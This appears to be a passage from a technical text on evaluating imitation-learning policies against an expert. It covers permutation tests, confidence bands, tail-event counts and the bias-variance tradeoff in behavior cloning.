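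Excess and shortfall quantify the differences in the plot, but sampling noise alone can make both positive. To check for this, the engineer can run a permutation test, which pools all the returns, randomly relabels them as expert or learner, and recomputes the Wasserstein distance, repeating the relabeling a thousand times. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. A distance below that threshold does not establish a match, because a test with few demonstrations misses many real differences.

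Confidence bands show how uncertain an estimate is. Suppose, as before, that the expert always gets 10 and the learner gets 11 in 95% of episodes and −9 in the rest. There are 200 demonstrations and 2,000 rollouts, and exactly 100 of the rollouts return −9. The average return of the rollouts is 10, with a 95% margin of about 0.2, so it matches the expert's average and doesn't reveal the −9 returns.

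To cover both curves with 95% confidence, the engineer can use a 97.5% margin for each. The margins are 0.105 for the expert and 0.033 for the learner, which add up to 0.138. Subtracting 0.138 from the gap between the curves gives a lower limit on each area, and adding it gives an upper limit. If returns cannot go below −9, the shortfall is between 0 and 3.6, and the excess is at least 0.8. On this evidence, the learner is often better than the expert and might never be worse, although its true shortfall is 0.95.

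The bands miss the disasters because the DKW margin is 0.138 everywhere on the curve, which is large next to a probability of 0.05. Counting tail episodes gives a much tighter estimate. The engineer chooses a danger threshold before the test, say 0, and counts the episodes below it. The learner has 100 in 2,000, which puts its true rate between about 4% and 6%. The expert has none in 200, which puts her rate at no more than 1.5% with 95% confidence. These ranges don't overlap, so the count clearly shows the difference.

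More rollouts would improve only the learner's side of the comparison. With 200 demonstrations, the expert's curve would still have a margin of error of about 0.1, and we couldn't tell whether her disaster rate is 1% or one in a million.

These calculations assume independent episodes. A hundred drives on the same icy day provide less evidence about a driving program than a hundred drives on different days. Each training run also needs its own check, because the same method can produce a safe policy in one run and a dangerous one in another. In one of Mead and colleagues' driving tests, two of the eight runs trained on only the worst episodes never learned to reach the goal. The main plot omits those two runs, but an appendix includes them.

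### Bias and variance

A simple criterion or policy can introduce bias, an error that more data will not correct. A richer criterion or policy can fit the expert better, but it has higher variance, meaning that the result depends more on which episodes are in the dataset. With 20 demonstrations, for example, the worst 5% is a single episode, so a learner trained to match the worst 5% copies whatever happened in that episode.

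Lazzati and Metelli compare ordinary behavior cloning with RS-BC, which tracks past rewards, and find both effects. The table gives the extra Wasserstein error from using the method less suited to the expert.

| Demonstrations | Ignoring past rewards when the expert uses memory | Tracking past rewards when the expert is Markovian |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 80 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| 300 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
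| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.001 |

With 20 demonstrations, tracking past rewards unnecessarily does about as much harm as ignoring them when they matter. With 10,000, unnecessary tracking does almost no harm, while ignoring past rewards when they matter does more harm than it did with fewer demonstrations. This favours the policy that tracks past rewards when data is plentiful, but in the problems with 300 states even 10,000 demonstrations were too few.

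An engineer can test whether the expert uses memory by training two policies on part of the data, one with the running total and one without, and comparing how well they predict her actions in the rest. If the running total improves the predictions, it is worth keeping. This test cannot settle how much weight to give rare disasters, because held-out demonstrations without disasters provide no direct evidence of what the expert's disasters are like or how often they happen.
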